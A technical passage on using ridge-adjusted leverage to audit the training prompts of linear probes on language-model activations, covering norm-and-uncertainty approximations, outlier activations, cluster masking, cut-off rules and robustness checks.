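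h_i(λ) = w_i v_i / (1 + w_i v_i), with v_i = x_iᵀ J_(−i)⁻¹ x_i

This is exact. The quantity v_i is large when the other prompts and the penalty only weakly constrain the probe's score along x_i.

Now suppose that x_i = r_i u_i, where r_i is the length of the activation vector and u_i is a uniformly random direction, independent of the other prompts. For any fixed matrix M, the average of u_iᵀMu_i over all directions is tr(M)/d, so v_i is on average r_i² tr(J_(−i)⁻¹)/d. Removing one prompt hardly changes this trace. With 450 prompts and 4,096 dimensions, the change is less than 0.03%. All the prompts therefore share one number,

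γ = tr(J⁻¹)/d

which is unrelated to the margin γ of the support vector machine, and

h_i ≈ w_i r_i² γ / (1 + w_i r_i² γ)

The direction u_i no longer appears. With the same n and d, random differences in direction give v_i/r_i² a standard deviation of less than 1% of its mean, whatever the other activations are. The argument relies on the other prompts' weights being independent of prompt i, which is only approximately true because all the weights come from one fit.

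With γ = 1, the formula gives:

| Fitted probability | r² | w·r²·γ | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.98 | 4 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The last two prompts have activations of the same length and differ only in the probe's confidence. A prompt with a fitted probability of 0.98 would need an r² of about 51 to reach a leverage of 0.50.

Tang and Ye study elliptical distributions, which generalize this model by having a fixed matrix stretch the random direction before the random length multiplies it. The formula has the same form, but γ also depends on the matrix. Gaussian activations are a special case in which the length hardly varies. With 4,096 independent coordinates of equal variance, the standard deviation of r² is about 2% of its mean. The ranking then depends almost entirely on the fitted probabilities, as Bellec's result on v_i implies.

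A least-squares probe weights all prompts equally, so for Gaussian activations their leverages are nearly equal and any ranking reflects chance alone. Bellec proves this near-equality for linear models with Gaussian noise and any convex penalty. With high probability, every leverage lies within a constant times √(log n / n) of the mean.

### Mean leverage in a theory of ridge probes

The same γ appears in the theory that Gao and colleagues use to explain how the penalty affects a probe's accuracy. They assume Gaussian activations with r² close to 1 and labels from a logistic model, and let n and d grow in proportion. Three equations then determine the behaviour of the fitted probe. The third, in the notation used here, is

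1 − d/n + γλ_R = E[2σ(−κZ) / (1 + γw)]

Here σ is the logistic function, κ is the strength of the true signal, Z is a standard normal variable that gives a prompt's position along the signal direction, and w is the prompt's weight after fitting. λ_R sets the size of the penalty (λ_R/2d)‖β‖², which is added to the mean loss. If the loss is summed instead, the equivalent setting is λ = nλ_R/d.

Gao and colleagues don't discuss leverage, but one can derive its mean from this equation. With r² = 1, the approximation above gives 1/(1 + γw) = 1 − h. The factor 2σ(−κZ) averages to 1 and accounts for the dependence of the labels on the activations. The right-hand side is therefore 1 minus the mean leverage, and rearranging gives

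df(λ)/n = d/n − γλ_R

Algebra gives the same result without any assumption about the activations, as long as the probe has no intercept. The eigenvalues of J are λ + τ_k, where the τ_k are the eigenvalues of XᵀWX, including zeros, so λ·tr(J⁻¹) = d − df(λ). Dividing by n and substituting λ = nλ_R/d gives the equation above. We need the Gaussian theory only to predict γ before fitting.

A probe with 450 prompts and 4,096 dimensions has a d/n of 9.1. Since mean leverage lies between 0 and 1, γλ_R must lie between 8.1 and 9.1. If d is small enough for an unpenalized estimate to exist, γ stays finite as the penalty goes to zero, so mean leverage tends to d/n, the classical value.

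Gao and colleagues used real activations to test the theory's prediction that the ratio n/d largely determines accuracy. They varied the number of training prompts in 12 combinations of model, dataset and layer, and compared held-out accuracy with a predictor based on the theory. With the best penalty from a grid, the median rank correlation was 0.86. This is good evidence that the theory describes average behaviour, but much weaker evidence about individual prompts, whose activations can depart from the theory in ways that don't show up in an average.

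### Dominant directions

Real activations often vary much more in some directions than in others. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) counted how many principal components explain a given share of the variance at each layer of several language models. In Gemma, Llama and OLMo-2, the number fell gradually with depth. In GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, it fell sharply in the middle layers, where very few components were enough to explain 95% of the variance, and rose again only in the last layers.

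Dominant directions weaken the link between norm and leverage. The other prompts vary a lot along a dominant direction, so they already determine the probe's coefficient along it, and extra length in that direction adds little to v_i. For example, suppose the other prompts and the penalty contribute a curvature of 10,000 along a dominant direction and 2 along a weaker one perpendicular to it. Prompt A has activation (30, 0) and prompt B has (3, 4), and both have a fitted probability of 0.5. A's vector is six times as long as B's, but its leverage is only 0.02, compared with 0.67 for B.

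Averaging over directions also works less well when only a few directions matter. If K directions contribute equally to v_i and the activations are Gaussian, the standard deviation of v_i is about √(2/K) of its mean, which is 2% for 4,096 directions but 32% for 20. With few directions, the ranking therefore contains information about where a prompt lies that the norm-and-uncertainty formula leaves out.

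### Very large coordinates

Li and Subramani found that the mid-layer collapse coincided with unusually large coordinates. The largest absolute activation reached about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. These figures are maxima, so a few tokens may account for them.

Researchers call such values massive activations, and they tend to occur at the start of the text. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested whether a change of architecture would remove them, by giving models with 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for their output. The outlier reappeared inside the new channel, again in a fixed dimension at the start token. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), the vector at a token with a massive activation keeps nearly the same direction and length across later middle layers,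 and nearly the same direction across inputs.

The effect on leverage depends on how many prompts in the dataset have the large value. If every prompt has about the same value, the coordinate behaves like a column of ones, and an unpenalized intercept absorbs it. If only one prompt has it, that prompt's leverage is close to 1. For example, with a single value of 8,000, λ = 1 and no other contribution to the score, the margin is 15 and the leverage is 0.94. But the coefficient on that coordinate is only 0.002, so deleting the outlier would change the logit of a prompt with a value of 1 there by just 0.002. The high leverage shows that the probe fits the outlier almost independently of the other prompts, but it's a poor guide to how much deleting the outlier would change their logits.

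How the researcher combines tokens determines which of these cases applies. A last-token activation normally excludes the start token. An average over all tokens includes the start token's activation divided by the number of tokens, so the large coordinate mostly reflects how short the prompt is, and very short prompts may rank higher for that reason alone. An average over the last 8 tokens, as in Tsatsos's study, would include the start token only for prompts of 8 tokens or fewer.

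Standardizing the coordinates limits the problem, because one coordinate can then add at most n − 1 to a prompt's squared length, which is 449 for 450 prompts. The average squared length is d, so with 4,096 dimensions a single outlying coordinate can raise a typical prompt's squared length by about 11%. If the same prompt is an outlier in many coordinates, the increases add up.

### How clusters hide their members

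Near-identical prompts lower each other's leverage. Suppose k prompts have the same activation, perpendicular to the activations of all other prompts, and w‖x‖²/λ = 4 for each. With the weights held fixed, each has a leverage of 4/(1 + 4k).

| Copies | Leverage of each | Total for the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.98 |

Ten copies of a prompt together almost completely determine the probe's behaviour in their direction, but none of them would appear near the top of a ranking where the mean leverage is 0.2. Statisticians call this masking. *A Fast Algorithm for Robust Regression with Penalised Trimmed Squares* (2009) describes how points with small individual leverages can together form a high-leverage group.

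Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) show in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* how masking affects deletion estimates in ordinary linear regression. In one simulation, 1,000 points centred on x = 0 follow a line of slope −1, and ten more form a clump near x = 25. The fitted slope is 0.52 with the clump and −0.99 without it. Adding up the exact effects of single deletions misses this change of sign. That method selects a mixture of clump points and ordinary ones as the ten most influential, and it predicts that the slope will stay positive. A greedy search, which repeatedly removes the most influential point and refits, finds exactly the ten clump points.

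Leverage would have flagged the clump in this simulation, because the fit has only two coefficients. Each clump point has a leverage of about 0.10, which is well below the 0.71 it would have without the other nine but still nearly 50 times the mean of 0.002. In a probe with a mean leverage of 0.2, the same score would put a prompt in the lower part of the ranking.

*Multiple Influential Point Detection in High-Dimensional Spaces* constructs an example closer in shape to probe data, with 100 observations in 1,000 dimensions. Ten of the observations are near-copies of the one with the most extreme response. According to the paper, a leave-one-out measure is likely to miss many of them. The paper also covers the opposite error, swamping, in which influential points make ordinary ones look influential.

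Existing remedies need adapting. *Identification of multiple high leverage points in logistic regression* (Imon and Hadi, 2013) addresses groups of high-leverage points. The 2009 paper first looks for a clean subset whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, then measures leverage relative to that subset. This can't work directly when d exceeds n, because every subset then has a covariance determinant of zero. A greedy search can be used on probes, but it requires a refit after each removal. Huang and colleagues found contrived datasets on which it fails, but no realistic ones when each step used exact deletion effects.

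A check that takes less computation uses H_TT, the block of the hat matrix for a group T of related prompts. The largest eigenvalue of H_TT measures the group's leverage. For identical copies with equal weights, it equals the total in the table, so ten copies score 0.98. Adding prompts to a group never lowers this eigenvalue, so the right comparison is with random groups of the same size. Groups can be defined by template or subject, and clustering the activations by cosine similarity may reveal others.

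### Cut-offs

Hoaglin and Welsch, in *The Hat Matrix in Regression and ANOVA*, presented the hat matrix as a way to find exceptional data points, and the usual cut-off of twice the mean leverage comes from them. For a ridge fit the cut-off becomes 2df(λ)/n, which is below 1 whenever the mean leverage is below 0.5, so the rule can flag prompts again. In the worked spectrum at λ = 1, the mean is 0.22, so the rule would flag any prompt with leverage above 0.44.

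But nobody has established how often the rule flags ordinary prompts. In the norm-and-uncertainty model, that rate can vary widely even when no activation is unusual. For example, γr² could equal 1 for every prompt. If all the fitted probabilities then lie between 0.3 and 0.7, the leverages lie between 0.17 and 0.20, and the rule flags nothing. If instead 90% of the prompts have a fitted probability of 0.98 and the other 10% have 0.5, the mean leverage is 0.037, the cut-off is 0.075, and the rule flags all of the uncertain 10%. In general, the rule can flag between none and just under half of the prompts.

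Replacing the mean with the median makes the cut-off less sensitive to a few extreme scores, but it still doesn't provide an error rate. It's more honest to decide in advance how many prompts to inspect, say 20, and to inspect them in ranked order.

### Checking a ranking

**Compare it with norm and uncertainty.** The approximation above predicts a leverage for every prompt from r_i and w_i, once γ is known. The estimate has the same form as Bellec's approximation to a common v_i, with r_i² added:

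γ ≈ Σ_i h_i / Σ_i w_i r_i²(1 − h_i)

If the intercept is unpenalized, the auditor first measures r_i from the weighted mean activation and subtracts the intercept's share from each leverage. The auditor then computes the rank correlation of the actual leverages with the predicted ones, and separately with r_i² alone. A correlation near 1 with r_i² means that sorting the prompts by norm would have given almost the same ranking. This isn't necessarily a fault, since long activations can matter to the fit, but the norm is then a simpler explanation of the ranking.

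Prompts whose actual and predicted leverages disagree are often the most interesting. A leverage far above the prediction indicates that the prompt's activation points in a direction few other prompts share. A leverage far below the prediction indicates that the prompt shares its main directions with many others, either because it belongs to a cluster or because its activation's length lies along a dominant direction.

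To see how fragile the ranking is, the auditor refits the probe with the penalty λ changed to about λ/3 and then 3λ, and recomputes the leverages each time. This check isn't meant for choosing a new λ. In the earlier example with activations (1, 0) and (−3, −1), changing λ from 1 to 0.1 reversed the order of the two prompts. For a longer list, the overlap between the top 20 at each penalty is easier to interpret than a correlation over all the prompts. Two unrelated lists of 20 from 450 prompts would share about one prompt on average.

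**Refitting on shuffled labels** shows how much of the ranking comes from the activations alone. Li and Subramani use a similar control for accuracy. They give each word form a random class, train the same kind of probe, and subtract its accuracy from that of the real probe. Probes on early layers predicted a word's base form with an accuracy of 0.8 to 1.0, but the difference from the control was close to zero. For grammatical features such as tense and number, the difference was 0.4 to 0.6.

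If the top 20 prompts are much the same under shuffled labels, their position has little to do with the concept the probe is meant to detect. They may still be worth checking for other problems, such as activations taken from the wrong token. One can also compare each prompt's leverage with its own values over 100 shuffles, keeping λ fixed. If the labels were unrelated to the activations, a prompt would exceed all 100 values with a probability of 1/101, so four or five of 450 prompts would do so by chance. Exceeding all 100 doesn't show that a prompt's label is wrong, because a correct label that follows the general pattern also differs from a random one. Shuffling is of no use for a least-squares probe, because its leverages don't depend on the labels.

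Gao and colleagues' resampling test, which drops a random fifth of the training data in each run, can also check a leverage ranking. With their 20 runs, each prompt appears in about 16. Ranks are easier to compare across runs than raw scores, because leverage tends to rise when fewer prompts share the same directions. Ordinary bootstrap samples are unsuitable because they contain duplicate prompts, and the copies of a prompt split its leverage.

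Resampling also reveals small clusters. In the table of copies, a prompt with one duplicate has a leverage of 0.44, which rises to 0.80 in the runs that drop the duplicate. The leverage of a prompt in a cluster of ten rises only from 0.10 to 0.12 if two of the ten drop out. Detecting larger clusters therefore requires the group calculation, or resampling that drops whole groups at a time.

A ranking can pass all of these checks and still be a poor guide to influence. A direct test is to refit the probe exactly without the top-ranked prompts, then compare the change with what happens when randomly chosen prompts are left out instead.

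### Evidence from language-model data

No published study appears to have tested ridge-adjusted leverage as a way to audit a probe's training set. Ozkale and colleagues designed their diagnostics for data with strongly correlated predictors, not for probes.

The closest large experiment with language data addresses a different task. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, use leverage to choose documents for training a language model. An embedding model turns each document into a vector z of length 1. Given a matrix X of n documents already selected, a candidate's score is

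zᵀ(XᵀX/n + λI)⁻¹z

The algorithm starts from a few random documents, adds the candidates with the highest scores, updates the matrix and repeats. Like v_i, the score compares a vector with a set that doesn't include it, so it can exceed 1. The score uses no labels, fitted probabilities or weights, and because all the vectors have the same norm, norm doesn't affect the ranking.

The method selected more varied text than random sampling, scoring 204 against 168 on a standard measure of diversity. Ma and colleagues then trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens from each selection. When they kept half of the web documents, average accuracy on seven language tasks was 48.2% with leverage, 47.8% with the strongest competing diversity method and 47.7% with random selection. When they kept 40%, the figures were 48.9%, 48.4% and 47.7%.

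If document embeddings pointed in uniformly random directions, all candidates would have had nearly the same score, and the method would have done no better than random selection. The gain in diversity therefore suggests that leverage can detect real differences in direction between texts, which the norm-and-uncertainty formula leaves out. The experiment used no labels or classifier, so it did not test whether high-leverage prompts are mislabelled or whether removing them would change a probe.
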